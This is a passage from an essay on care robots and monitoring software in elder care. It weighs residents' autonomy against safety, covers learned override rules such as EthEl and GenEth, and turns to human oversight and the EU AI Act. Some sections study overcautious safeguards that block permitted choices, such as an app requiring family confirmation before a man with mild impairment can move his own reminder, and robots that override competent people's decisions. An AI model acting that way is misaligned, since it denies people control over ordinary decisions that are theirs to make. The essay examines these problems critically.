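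Staff can show that a measure is the least restrictive option only by considering real alternatives. A night worker alone at two in the morning may have none. But when staff say "nothing else works", often nobody has tried anything else, and a shortage of staff doesn't show that the resident needs the measure.

In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) argue that a carer's duty to keep people physically safe does not permit "any means". If it did, a carer could put someone in a straitjacket in a padded room, which would be the surest way to keep them safe. A carer should not normally leap on an older woman who opens a drawer full of kitchen knives, but might be obliged to if she were known to be suicidal. For someone with dementia who is well enough to live at home, even a warning about the knives could be irritating and out of place.

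They then ask what a robot may do on its own. It might take matches out of a person's hands, move between the person and a gas stovetop, or gently hold them back. They accept that someone controlling a robot remotely would be irresponsible not to use it to stop a person walking into heavy traffic. They object to letting the robot decide because it would have to classify acts as dangerous, and programmers can't foresee every situation. A robot that may remove matches might also remove a bottle of alcohol in case the person gets drunk and falls. The related paper *Granny and the robots* adds the example of a robot that stops someone climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. Both papers warn of a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

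Slippery-slope arguments are weak when people can stop partway, and people could permit a robot to intervene when a resident is in traffic but not when she wants a drink. The argument about classification is better, because although software has improved at recognising what people are doing, it would also have to judge whether a resident is entitled to take a particular risk. A camera can show that a woman is climbing on a chair to reach some biscuits, but not whether she understands the danger and thinks the biscuits are worth it.

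### Does the benefit outweigh the burden?

Defenders of safety can point out that wrongly overriding a refusal is easier to reverse than wrongly respecting one. Staff can remove an unnecessary sensor the next week, but a resident left without one she needed may break her hip and never walk alone again, which would also take away much of the freedom her refusal was supposed to protect. The home has a duty to look after her, and "she said no" may sound like an excuse for neglect if she no longer understood what she was refusing. This argument is strong for measures that are brief, mild and known to work, but weaker for a permanent one, because removing a sensor later can't undo a year of nights spent feeling watched.

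*The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972) is an important source of the argument for autonomy. Its title uses the term then current for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske had travelled to Denmark and Sweden to see how services there exposed them to ordinary risks. In Stockholm, members of a youth club had to find their own way home from parts of the city they had never visited. In Örebro, a foreman taught deaf workers to watch their lathes closely because they could not hear when a machine was about to break.

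Dignity of risk is the view that being allowed to take ordinary risks is part of being respected. Perske concluded that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety", because constant protection damages people's self-respect and development and lowers them in the eyes of others. When a boy got lost in freezing woods near an American institution, two teenage residents had to ask permission to join the search, and they found him. Staff had not thought of them as capable of helping.

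Some of this argument applies poorly to old age. Perske hoped that risk would help young people grow, whereas a woman with dementia will probably lose abilities whatever the home does. He also asked for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, matched to what each person could manage, so his essay doesn't support letting residents face unlimited danger. His point about how others see a protected person applies much better. A woman whom staff check, steer and correct all day may come to seem like someone with no opinions worth asking about. *Dignity of Risk* (2011) raises the same question about a frail older woman who lives alone and loves her apartment but may fall there.

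Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, give the most developed argument for ranking autonomy above safety. They worked on a European project that adapted a robot, Care-O-bot, as a home companion for older people who were frail and isolated but had capacity. They list six values for its design (autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness) and argue that autonomy should normally take priority when these conflict.

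One argument against overriding a resident's refusal is that an older person is as much an adult as a younger one. If a middle-aged man depends on his daughter for meals and laundry, her disapproval doesn't decide whom he may see. Anyone who wants to treat an older man differently must point to a relevant difference. Poor mobility or some forgetfulness is not enough, since younger people with the same problems keep the right to make their own mistakes. If a resident would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walker, a care robot should not interfere, and she should be able to switch off its reminders.

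Sorell and Draper make exceptions for major harm. A robot should refuse an order to drop its owner from a balcony, because it normally could not tell whether the owner was competent to give that order. It may sometimes have to report a fall against the person's wishes. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but they want the threshold for major harm to stay high, since otherwise safety would leave too little room for autonomy. They don't say exactly where the threshold lies, which is the point at issue in many disputes about fall sensors. Their ranking doesn't settle the 84-year-old woman's case either, because they wrote it for people without cognitive impairment.

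Being overruled can be a harm in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a person's good includes being respected as an independent agent, counting injuries and years of life is not enough to determine whether interference benefits her. On Kantian views, overruling a competent adult for her own benefit treats her merely as a means to her own good. Even if this harm counts for less when a resident lacks capacity, she can still feel it. Based on TELEHPAD's published result, a home with eight residents who all object to their cameras would override their refusals for about 2,900 resident-nights to spare one of them a serious fall.

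### The relational view

On a relational view, autonomy depends on support from other people. The woman can refuse a sensor effectively only if someone explains what it does, remembers what she said yesterday and tells the night shift. A worker who writes "declined" in her file and does nothing more leaves her to make the decision without that support.

Sorell and Draper distinguish autonomy, which means choosing for oneself and acting on the choice, from independence, which means being able to do so without other people's consent, help or resources. Someone who can't get out of bed alone has lost independence but may still have autonomy over when she gets up, as long as a carer will act on her decision.

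Sorell and Draper consider the objection that their ranking is "too individualistic" because it counts carers as threats to autonomy but leaves out their work and sacrifices. Perhaps people should have less freedom to take risks the more they depend on others, since an injury would give their carers more work. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, also discuss tensions between older people, professional carers and relatives when a robot monitors someone at home.

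Sorell and Draper reply that autonomous older people do not necessarily overburden their carers, and that their robot's intended users have only moderate disabilities. In general, they put the burden of proof on carers who want a veto. Their reply leaves out the hardest cases, such as a daughter who gets up every night to help her mother and will have to nurse her if she breaks a hip. The daughter's exhaustion is a good reason to get help or to tell her mother that she can't go on, but not to install a sensor in secret, which would relieve her without giving her mother a chance to respond.

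Families can also misuse the relational view by presenting their own decision as support for the resident's. One check is whether their help could have led the resident to an answer the family didn't want. If three relatives talk to the woman every evening until she agrees to the sensor, they are wearing her down.

### A competent man refuses a fall sensor

Draper, Sorell and colleagues gave focus groups the scenario of Louis, who does not want a robot to alert people when he falls. Suppose Louis is 81, lives alone, understands that he could spend a night on the floor and would rather risk that than have his son telephone after every stumble. Overriding his refusal would not be justified, because he has decision-making capacity and endangers nobody else, even though serious harm may be fairly likely and an alert would probably bring faster help.

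Louis's son may still try to change his mind. He could offer a pendant that Louis presses himself, or a sensor that asks Louis first. Sorell and Draper prefer such technology, which lets the user decide whether a fall is an emergency. They would also let competent but medically frail people trigger a rescue themselves instead of leaving that judgement to outside monitors. Louis can't trigger a rescue if he is unconscious, and he should hear this plainly before he chooses. A neighbour who finds him unconscious should still call an ambulance, because refusing a sensor doesn't mean refusing rescue.

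### The woman who unplugs her sensor

The argument fails in the woman's case tonight because staff have not assessed her capacity to make this decision or tried simpler remedies, such as a second socket.

Suppose staff try these remedies, establish that she lacks capacity, and find that she still objects because she hates people knowing when she gets up. Whether to override her then depends on the likely harm and on how much the sensor upsets her. If her record shows one fall without injury and the sensor distresses her every night, staff should leave it out. If she has fallen three times in a month, lain on the floor for hours and takes blood thinners, the case for a silent sensor is much stronger, especially if her distress passes within a minute. Even then, staff should set an end date. Two weeks would show whether the sensor brings help sooner and whether she settles. If help comes no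 sooner and she is still distressed, staff no longer have a reason to override her.

### Gas left burning in a shared building

Suppose a man with mild dementia has gone to bed three times with a gas ring burning, and other families live above him. Because this endangers his neighbours, staff or relatives may act whether or not he has capacity. There is also more reason to expect a device that cuts off the gas to work than a fall alert, because it removes the source of the danger without waiting for a responder. It could still fail if the sensor is badly placed or the valve is faulty.

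Danger to others justifies overriding a resident's refusal only as far as needed to remove that danger. *Granny and the robots* describes a smart home that a team developed for one man with dementia after consulting his daughter and care workers and recording his habits. The cooker and taps switched off if he left them on for some time, but he could override the shut-off. A similar device might let the man in the shared building cook while protecting the people upstairs. If he regularly turned the gas back on and forgot it again, an electric hob that cuts out when nobody is in the kitchen would be a reasonable next step, even against his wishes. A robot that stood between him and the stove would be harder to justify, because it would also stop him from cooking when it was safe.

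It also matters who caused the danger. Mrs Archer lost her cooker after a fire that her granddaughter caused. Without evidence that Mrs Archer's own cooking was dangerous, the argument for taking the cooker away fails.

### Walking out on a winter night

The strongest of the four cases for overriding a refusal is that of a resident with dementia who opens the front door at three in the morning, wearing a nightdress, when it is five degrees below zero. She could come to serious harm within hours, and a worker at the door can prevent it. Even a soft paternalist would stop her, as the bystander stops the man at the bridge, to find out whether she knows how cold it is and where she is going.

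*Granny and the robots* describes a smart home, designed around one man, that prompted him before alerting staff. When he got up at night, the toilet light came on and a voice suggested that he go there. If he went near the door, a recording of his daughter encouraged him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted care staff in the building. His continence and sleep improved, which is encouraging, but this is only one man using a system built for him. One drawback of the recording is that a resident who believes her daughter is in the flat may start looking for her.

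Stopping the woman once doesn't justify locking her in every night. *Granny and the robots* compares such confinement to imprisonment without trial, and Sharkey and Sharkey want technology to comply with existing legal procedures for restricting someone's liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further test of whether people would agree to an interference if they had suitable knowledge and motives. Most people would probably agree to be stopped at the door in a nightdress in the frost, but far fewer would agree to a door that stays locked in July, or when they have put on a coat and someone is free to walk with them.

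## Writing override rules into a system

A night worker who finds a resident at the front door can notice the frost, the nightdress and the look on her face within seconds. Software can respond to such things only if somebody has decided in advance which facts count and what to do when they conflict. Writing these rules takes work, but residents and relatives can then read them and object before anybody is overruled, which they can't do with the unwritten habits of night staff.

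### The Andersons' medication reminder

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, built one of the earliest systems of this kind. When an older person does not take a medicine, EthEl, their medication reminder, can accept the refusal, remind the person again or notify an overseer, such as a doctor. In Scientific American, they described a robot that uses a learned principle to work out how often to remind a patient.

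For each medicine, the overseer enters the time it is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit of taking it and how long it would take for that benefit to be lost. The software converts these entries into scores for three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the person's autonomy. Scores run from −2 for seriously violating a duty to +2 for fully satisfying it.

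The Andersons and Chris Armen had already built MedEthEx, a program that learned to balance these duties. It advised health workers whose patient had refused a recommended treatment on whether to accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that this dilemma allowed 18 combinations of scores, and that the program needed only four cases with known answers to learn a rule covering the rest. Under the rule, a worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forfeit a large benefit. A refusal may not be fully autonomous if, for example, the patient doesn't understand the facts, is in pain or is afraid.

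Let ΔH, ΔG and ΔA be the score for challenging the refusal minus the score for accepting it, on harm, good and autonomy. The rule is then to challenge when

ΔA ≥ −2 and (ΔH ≥ 1 or ΔG ≥ 3)

Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 on autonomy, and accepting a less autonomous one scores +1. Challenging either scores −1. ΔA, the score for challenging minus the score for accepting, is therefore −3 for a fully autonomous refusal, and the rule never permits challenging one. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* that they ruled out the worst autonomy score because they would not force a patient to take a treatment.

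### One missed dose

Suppose the 84-year-old woman has a heart tablet due at 8 a.m. and says "later". Her doctor entered a maximum harm of 2, reached after eight hours, and a maximum benefit of 1, lost over the same eight hours. The doctor also judged that her refusals of medicine are not fully autonomous, so ΔA is −2.

These numbers are hypothetical. The example also assumes that harm and lost benefit build up steadily, and that each refusal starts a new count. If acting gains as many points as waiting loses, then t hours after a refusal

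ΔH = 2 × 2 × t/8 = t/2
ΔG = 2 × 1 × t/8 = t/4

| Time | Hours since last refusal | ΔH | ΔG | ΔA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Accept "later" |
| 9:00 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | Keep waiting |
| 10:00 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | Remind her; she refuses again |
| 11:00 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | Keep waiting |
| 12:00 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | Notify the doctor |

The system alerts the doctor at noon, four hours before the harm would reach its full extent. If the tablet were a vitamin that she could skip without harm, with a maximum benefit of 1, ΔG would never rise above 2 and the system would leave her alone. It would also leave her alone if the doctor had judged her refusal fully autonomous, even if the tablet were keeping her alive. The most important input is therefore the doctor's judgement of her autonomy, which the software does not check.

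Small design choices can also affect whether the doctor is notified in time. With a maximum harm of 1 instead of 2, each count would take four hours, and the system would notify the doctor at 4 p.m., when the harm was already complete. A designer would have to notice this and start the count for notifying earlier.

### Learning rules from experts' judgements

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a tool for deriving such rules in any field. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, scores each action on the relevant duties and states which is better. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's to get a positive case, and reverses the signs to get a negative case.

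A rule in GenEth is a list of minimum differences. The program starts with minimums so low that every case passes, then raises them until no negative case passes. If that also excludes a positive case, the program adds an alternative clause that covers it.

The published example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane. The ethicist would leave the driver in control, and the two actions differ only by 2 points of autonomy, so the program learns to reject actions that do much worse on autonomy. In the next case, the driver weaves between lanes on an empty road, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. Taking over gains 2 points for staying in lane and loses 2 for autonomy, so the program adds a clause under which a gain in lane-keeping justifies taking control. After six cases, the rule has five clauses.

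GenEth also detects contradictions, where the ethicist judges two cases differently although their scores are identical. The ethicist then has to correct a judgement, name a missing feature or use a finer scale. A care home could make the same check without software. If staff plug the sensor back in for one resident but not for her neighbour with the same record of falls, somebody should be able to explain the difference.

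### Whose judgements, and what do the scores measure?

Anderson and Anderson tested the learned rules by asking five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent. One of them worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions were also cases the program had learned from, so the result is weaker evidence about new cases than it first appears.

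Of the four dilemmas, the ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind. That dilemma is also the closest to the case of the woman and her sensor. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. By that standard, software should not overrule her on its own, but it could follow a rule that refers the question to a person.

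No residents judged the cases. Ethicists may be good at spotting inconsistencies, but they don't live with the sensors, and mothers and their adult children have been shown to disagree about monitoring. A home could put the same cases to residents, relatives and night staff and see where the resulting rules differ. Some philosophers reject relying on intuitions and would start from fixed moral duties, which would remove the need for a panel but still require someone to choose the duties.

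Choosing the scores is harder. Most people could agree that notifying a doctor intrudes more than a reminder, but the rule also depends on how much more. In the worked example, giving notification an autonomy score of −2 instead of −1 would lower ΔA to −3, and the system would never notify the doctor of a missed dose, however dangerous.

That score is plausible. In slides about a later eldercare robot, Anderson and Anderson (2017) score the effect on autonomy as 0 for a reminder, −1 for a warning and −2 for notifying somebody. This robot weighs seven duties, including keeping itself charged and preventing immobility, and follows a different learned rule. In the example on the slides, the scores for reminding, recharging and looking for a task each total −1, so adding up points would produce a three-way tie, but the learned rule selects reminding.

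Weighted sums also fail for the medication rule. For one point of harm to justify challenging a partly autonomous refusal, it has to outweigh two points of autonomy. Four points of harm would then outweigh three points of autonomy, and the program would challenge fully autonomous refusals too. The learned rule avoids this by never allowing a challenge to a fully autonomous refusal, however great the harm.

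GenEth relies on other parts of the software to account for time and probability before they fill in the scores. For a bed sensor, this is most of the difficulty, because the harm score depends on how likely the person is to fall, how often the alerts are false and whether anyone would arrive in time.

Even so, a written rule of this kind makes mistakes easier to trace, because a critic can find the clause and the cases behind a decision. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) implemented the method in a simulated robot and a real one designed for eldercare. This shows that a machine can run such rules, but not that residents would be better off or would think the rules fair.

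### Choices every rule must settle

Besides a rule about when to remind or notify, a working system needs rules for who may pause it, what happens when nobody answers, who hears about a refusal, when an override ends, what it logs, and what happens when the power or network fails.

Older people generally want to be able to turn a system off. An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, summarises earlier research on software assistants in which many preferred a system that acts only when asked. Some liked unprompted exercise reminders but insisted on being able to disable them. They also wanted to power the system off and to oversee what it shared, especially with health professionals. These are mostly stated preferences, and An identifies the use of assistants in shared settings such as nursing homes as a research gap. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Advancing Responsible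 Innovation in Agentic AI*, likewise recommend that people always be able to take back a decision they have handed to a household system, but this is a design proposal from a literature survey.

Override rules should specify how long a pause lasts as well as who controls it. A care worker who silences the bed sensor while washing a resident may forget to turn it back on, so her pause should end automatically after perhaps 20 minutes. If a resident switches the sensor off for the night, it should stay off all night, because restarting at 2 a.m. while she is asleep would mislead her about when she is being monitored.

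The right default when nobody answers depends on who was asked and what they were asked. A resident's silence after a suspected fall is a reason to send help, but silence when asked about a new sensor is not consent. If a responder doesn't answer, the system should send the alert to another person. If each responder has five minutes to answer, the third hears about a fall ten minutes after the first.

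A refusal is also information about the resident, and passing it on can be worse for her than the original request was. A nurse needs to know if she skips her heart tablet, but probably nobody needs to know if she skips her afternoon walk. Berlinger et al. (2026), who examined how developers of a companion robot think about ethics, recommend keeping such robots distinct from surveillance devices. A talking companion that tells a daughter about every refusal would blur that distinction. A sensible rule is to inform only people who may need to act, and to tell the resident that this will happen.

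Overrides should expire, because people rarely review a setting that causes them no trouble. The rule must also specify what happens on the expiry date. If staff have overridden a resident's refusal of a sensor for two weeks, the sensor should switch off at the end of that period unless somebody gives a new reason to keep it on. If it stays on until somebody objects, a temporary override can become permanent because staff are too busy to review it.

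The log should record each refusal or override, the reason for it, and the name of the person who decided. It should also record who set the rule, since Anderson and Anderson argue that a robot's designers are responsible for what it does. Other people can misuse these entries. For example, a relative could present ten refusals as signs of confusion when they might show that the device is unbearable. The resident should therefore be able to hear what the log contains and add her own account. The supplier can usually repair a fault without knowing what she said about it.

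The software may be unable to distinguish a pulled cable from a power cut, so when a signal is lost, the handheld should report that the sensor is offline and the cause is unknown, and a worker should find out why. Treating every lost signal as an emergency would bring staff running whenever a resident unplugs a sensor to refuse monitoring, and ignoring lost signals would leave staff believing that the sensor still works. An electronic lock also needs a mechanical way out, so that a power cut can't trap anyone. When the power returns, each device should go back to its last agreed setting, because a restart could otherwise cancel every refusal in the building.

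### AI-Care and its safeguards

Language models let a resident refuse or change something in her own words, but their output is less predictable than that of a fixed rule. In *AI-Care*, Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the model few decisions to make. Their prototype adds a voice assistant to a website that people with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias share with relatives who care for them from a distance. The assistant manages calendars and to-do lists and makes no treatment decisions.

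The software handles each request in a fixed sequence. It identifies the type of request, loads the person's records, and checks allergies, medication policies and permissions. It asks the user for any missing details, and if two calendar entries match, it lists them for the user to choose from. A small script then carries out that one task. Before changing any data, the software checks again for conflicts, so it can block a to-do item involving something the person is allergic to.

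The assistant can read but not change the caregiver-verified records of medicines and allergies. If the woman says she no longer takes her heart tablet, it stays on the list until a caregiver updates it. This protects her if the software mishears, but it also delays the correction when she is right. Override rules would fit well in the same kind of store, because nobody could change them by talking to the model. Her refusals should go in a record that she can add to herself. Otherwise, whoever controls the store also decides whether her refusals are recorded.

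The assistant logs every change it makes and every request it blocks for safety reasons. Caregivers can review the log and modify completed actions, but they can't reverse all of them. For example, a relative can reschedule an appointment but can't take back a message that someone has already read. Designers should identify which actions can't be undone and require approval for the important ones.

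Some of the assistant's features suit people who need time. It handles cancellations before anything else, sets no strict time limit for answers, and keeps unfinished requests even through a restart. Those saved requests also need an expiry date, because a question left over from yesterday may make no sense to someone who has forgotten making the request.

Four women with mild to moderate dementia, with a mean age of 84, tried the assistant. They created a to-do item, added a calendar entry and checked their allergy list. On average they rated it 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.5 for competence, and all four wanted it added to the website. The published spread of the competence ratings is too large for four scores averaging 4.5, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong. The pilot suggests that people with dementia can complete simple tasks with the assistant. Yadav and colleagues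 report no test of whether the safeguards catch dangerous requests or whether caregivers notice mistakes in the log.

### What people with cognitive impairment say about safeguards

Safeguards can become obstacles in daily use. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who had used health chatbots, memory training, health apps or conversational companions that relied on generative AI to varying degrees. They interviewed 31 directly. Seven doctors and seven relatives described how the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, used the systems.

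The systems limited what the AI would say, brought in another person before important steps, asked questions to keep users thinking, cut off long chats, and warned about recording and other risks. Some people valued these safeguards. One man trusted a chatbot more because it refused to tell him what was causing his dizziness and suggested he see a doctor.

In the most telling complaint, a man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, and the app required confirmation by a family member and a second person's face recognition. Such a lock might make sense for a medicine that is dangerous at the wrong hour, but as a general rule it prevents a man from deciding when his own phone should ring. Another participant, told to consult his family about things he could decide himself, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

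The effort safeguards require also adds up. One woman said that tasks she could once finish alone now took many steps and other people's involvement, and that handling all this was a heavy mental burden. Warnings worked poorly when people didn't understand them. A woman didn't fully understand a message telling her to contact her family, but she stopped what she was doing because of it, which would look like a successful warning on a screen.

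Nearly all participants with mild impairment described such tensions, but these rarely came up in accounts of people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that strict safeguards suit people with severe impairment. This group used the systems less, expected less of them, and often had carers press the buttons. They may also have been less able to recognise or express a problem. But some acceptance was real. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but was now just right for him.

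The interviews show how people experience safeguards, but not how many mistakes the safeguards prevented. The researchers' proposals for better designs are also untested. One is for software to adjust its strictness using signs such as slow answers, confusion or frustration, and to ask for fewer confirmations when a user repeatedly shows sound judgement. This could spare people pointless confirmations, but the software would in effect be assessing their capacity all day. Another is to let users mark decisions as their own. That would be simpler to build and easier for a resident to understand, so it seems the better one to try first.

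### A rule table for the unplugged sensor

The following table is an illustration that no organisation has tested as a standard, and local law may require more. It applies to the 84-year-old woman in the care home, whose silent bed sensor sends a message to the night worker. A home could choose different values for any of the numbers.

| Stage | Rule | Who would change it |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal | The handheld shows "sensor offline, cause unknown", and the worker looks in within 15 minutes. If the woman unplugged it or says no, it stays off until morning. | People who put safety first would reconnect it for the night. |
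| No answer from staff | The message goes to a second worker after 5 minutes and to the senior on call after 10. The system does nothing else. | Hardly anyone |
| Next morning | A worker she knows asks why, writes down her words and tries a simple remedy, such as a second socket. | Hardly anyone |
| Telling her daughter | Staff tell her if the woman agrees, or if they must consult her about a decision the woman can't make. | Many relatives would want to know at once. |
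| Further refusals | If she refuses on two of the next seven nights, a senior nurse arranges a capacity assessment within three days. The sensor stays off, and staff offer help to the toilet at 1:30. | People who put safety first would keep it on until the assessment. |
| She has capacity | Her refusal stands, and nobody installs a substitute without asking. Staff ask again after a fall or in three months. | Hard paternalists would allow an override if the danger were grave. |
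| She lacks capacity and the risk is lower | The sensor stays out if she has had fewer than three falls in the past month and has not lain on the floor for an hour. | People who put safety first would act after fewer falls. |
| She lacks capacity and the risk is higher | If alternatives have failed, the senior nurse may order the sensor for 14 nights, giving written reasons. | People who put autonomy first would demand a greater danger. |
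| During the override | The worker tells her that the sensor is on and may reconnect it once a night. If she pulls it out again, it stays off until morning. Three nights of marked distress end the override. | One side would reconnect it more often; the other would stop at the first sign of distress. |
| Expiry | The sensor switches off after the 14th night. The senior nurse may renew the order once, and any further renewal needs somebody from outside the home. | People who put safety first would leave it on until somebody ends it. |
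| Log | It records refusals, overrides, failures, reasons and names. The woman, her care staff and reviewers can read it. Her daughter can if the woman agrees or the law gives her access. The supplier sees only technical faults. | People who put privacy first would record less; some relatives would want full access. |
| Power or network failure | The handheld warns staff within two minutes, and they look in every hour if she accepts this. After a restart, a refused sensor stays off. | Some would visit more often. |
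| Review | On the 14th day, the senior nurse talks to her and compares response times, falls and distress with the two weeks before. If help came no sooner, the override ends. | People differ on how much distress faster help is worth. |

Reconnecting the sensor on the first night matters more if the sensor also stays on until the assessment. The first night, seven more nights and three days for the assessment can add up to 11 nights. With both changes, the woman could spend all of them with a sensor she has refused before anyone has found out whether the decision is hers to make.

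Under the current table, she could spend those 11 nights without the sensor. An average resident would have about a one in 500 chance of a fracture in that time, and the sensor would prevent only some of those fractures, if any. For a resident who has just had three falls in a week, the same calculation might justify an assessment the next day, which would be better than a longer override without one.

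A home can test the table on invented residents before using it on real ones. The table should let Louis, who understands the danger, refuse a fall sensor. A woman who unplugs everything at bedtime because she fears a fire should get a battery-powered sensor, if she is happy with it, without a capacity assessment. If staff or residents think a result is wrong, they can change the row that produced it and check that the other cases still come out right. GenEth does much the same with its clauses, but here the people who live and work with the rule would judge the cases.

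## Whether staff and families can oversee the system

The rule table for the unplugged sensor allows a night worker and a senior nurse to pause, reconnect and review it. This protects the 84-year-old woman only if they can tell when the system is wrong. Human oversight means that a named person is able to understand, question, correct and stop the system. A worker who follows every alert on her handheld may be doing useful work, but she isn't overseeing the system, because she would do the same if the alerts were wrong.

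Oversight has four conditions:

- The overseer knows what the system can miss.
- She has time to check.
- She has authority to act against it.
- She learns of its errors.

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. Permission to ignore an alert is of little use to a worker who has no time to check it. Even a well-trained worker will gradually come to misjudge the system if nobody tells her about the falls it missed.

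### A night worker, a daughter and a call centre

The table shows how three typical responders are likely to fare, although homes and contracts differ.

| Condition | Night worker with 30 residents | Daughter with a phone app | Remote call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the system can miss | Partly, from daily use | Seldom, unless the supplier explains it | Knows the product but not the resident |
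| Has time to check | Only between other tasks | Depends on her job and her sleep | Yes, but only from a distance |
| Has authority to act against it | Can usually dismiss an alert, seldom change a setting | Can change the app's settings, but may have no legal power to decide for her mother | Follows a script |
| Learns of its errors | Sees false alerts at once, hears of missed falls late or never | Mostly when she visits | Only if somebody reports back |

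A night worker mainly lacks the time to oversee the system. Suppose she works ten hours and spends seven of them washing and turning residents and taking them to the toilet. If alerts come at random, about seven in ten will reach her while she is with another resident, and she can check them only by leaving that person.

The daughter is more likely to lack knowledge. Lauren Smith had no way to find out from another county that the dog might be setting off her father's sensor. A supplier could tell relatives what commonly causes each sensor to give wrong readings, and relatives could compare the app with what they see whenever they visit.

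Call centre staff are employed to answer alerts, but they may be unable to check them. In the South Australian pilot, operators could only pass each alert on to the home. Operators in that position add a step to the response without adding oversight. They also may not hear what the worker found in the bedroom, though the home could easily report each alert back as true, false or unclear.

### Trusting wrong outputs and dismissing right ones

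Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead a worker to act on a wrong output, for example by taking a resident to the toilet because the handheld reports restlessness, without noticing that he is in pain. It can also lead a worker to do nothing when a resident needs help. If a heavy blanket presses on the bed sensor, the screen may show that the 84-year-old woman is in bed, and the worker may walk past her door while she lies on the floor.

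The opposite failure is dismissing a correct output. Alert fatigue is one cause, but a worker may also dismiss an alert because it doesn't fit what she knows about the resident. If a resident has slept until 6 a.m. every night for a year, an alert at 2 a.m. looks like a fault.

The same worker can trust the system both too little and too much, because she finds out about false alerts more easily than missed falls. She discovers a false alert as soon as she reaches the room. When the system misses a fall, she isn't notified, and if the resident gets up unaided, nobody may ever know. Her experience therefore leads her to distrust alerts and to trust their absence, although their absence may be less reliable.

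Dismissing an alert without checking can sometimes be reasonable. Let p be the system's precision, B the benefit of answering a true alert and C the cost of one trip, including the interruption to other residents' care. Answering is worthwhile when

p × B > C

At the 1.7 percent precision in the earlier example, staff who answer every alert make nearly 60 trips for each fallen resident they reach. At five minutes a trip, that is nearly five hours of work. Many people would say that reaching the resident is worth that time, but a night worker can't find those five hours by herself. The home decides how many alerts she gets when it chooses the product, the threshold and the number of staff. The number of trips per fall also differs between residents, since an alert about a woman who has fallen three times this month is more likely to be true.

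Homes can correct the uneven feedback by deliberately looking for missed events. For example, a worker could lie in various positions on the floor of an empty bedroom and check whether an alert arrives. Even if the system detects all 30 staged falls, it could still be missing almost one in ten, because 30 trials are too few to rule that out. Real falls are also harder to detect than staged ones. The exercise would still show staff that the system can fail, and perhaps where in the room it does.

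### Medication warnings

Prescribing software measures dismissed warnings better than fall sensors do, because it can record each warning and what the doctor did next. In 2008, Jerry Gurwitz and colleagues published a randomised trial in 29 units of two large long-term care facilities. All units had computerised prescribing, and some also had software that warned doctors about possible problems. Residents had 10.8 adverse drug events per 100 resident-months with the warnings and 10.4 without them. After adjustment, the results were consistent with anything from 8 percent fewer events to 23 percent more with the warnings. The trial is old, but it shows that warning a qualified person does not always help the patient.

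A later evaluation suggests how this happens. *Decision Support Tools in Adult Long-term Care Facilities*, a review of 17 studies, describes a system that De Wit and colleagues examined. It combined residents' medicines with two weeks of laboratory results and raised an alert when, for example, a resident with failing kidneys was on a drug whose dose should then be lower. Staff had created 39 rules since 2008. The evaluation calculated each rule's efficiency:

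efficiency = actions taken / (new alerts + repeat alerts)

Only three rules exceeded 10 percent, and two never led to any action.

Low efficiency doesn't prove that doctors were careless. Suppose a doctor considers a warning, decides the drug is still the best choice and then gets the same warning every week for ten weeks. The rule scores zero out of ten, although she made one sensible decision and the software didn't save it. Another doctor might ignore ten warnings that could each have prevented harm, and the score would be the same. Someone has to review the patients' records to tell these cases apart.

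Karen Nanji and colleagues published such a review of American outpatient clinics in 2014. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 79 percent of recommendations based on a patient's age. In a sample covering all kinds of warnings, the reviewers judged about 53 percent of overrides appropriate. Outpatients are usually healthier than care home residents, so these figures may not apply in care homes. But if roughly half of all overrides are mistakes, a high override rate doesn't prove that a home's software is useless or that its doctors are obstinate.

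The best evidence would combine records of how doctors respond to the software's advice with data on residents' health. *Supporting clinical rules engine in the adjustment of medication (SCREAM)*, a trial protocol, describes such a design for nursing homes. The researchers randomly assign the homes' main doctors to receive the software's advice or provide usual care. They record whether doctors follow the advice and compare hospital referrals, delirium, falls and deaths between the two groups. The design can't show whether each refusal was right, since doctors may reject advice more often for their sickest patients.

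Bed sensors have the same problem with repeated alerts. If the 84-year-old woman's alert goes off every night for a trip she makes safely, the system should let staff record that they have considered it, and should raise it again only when something changes. Otherwise staff have to make the same decision every night and eventually start ignoring the alert.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has a general rule on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act calls the company that makes a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In elder care, the deployer would often be the care home.

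Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
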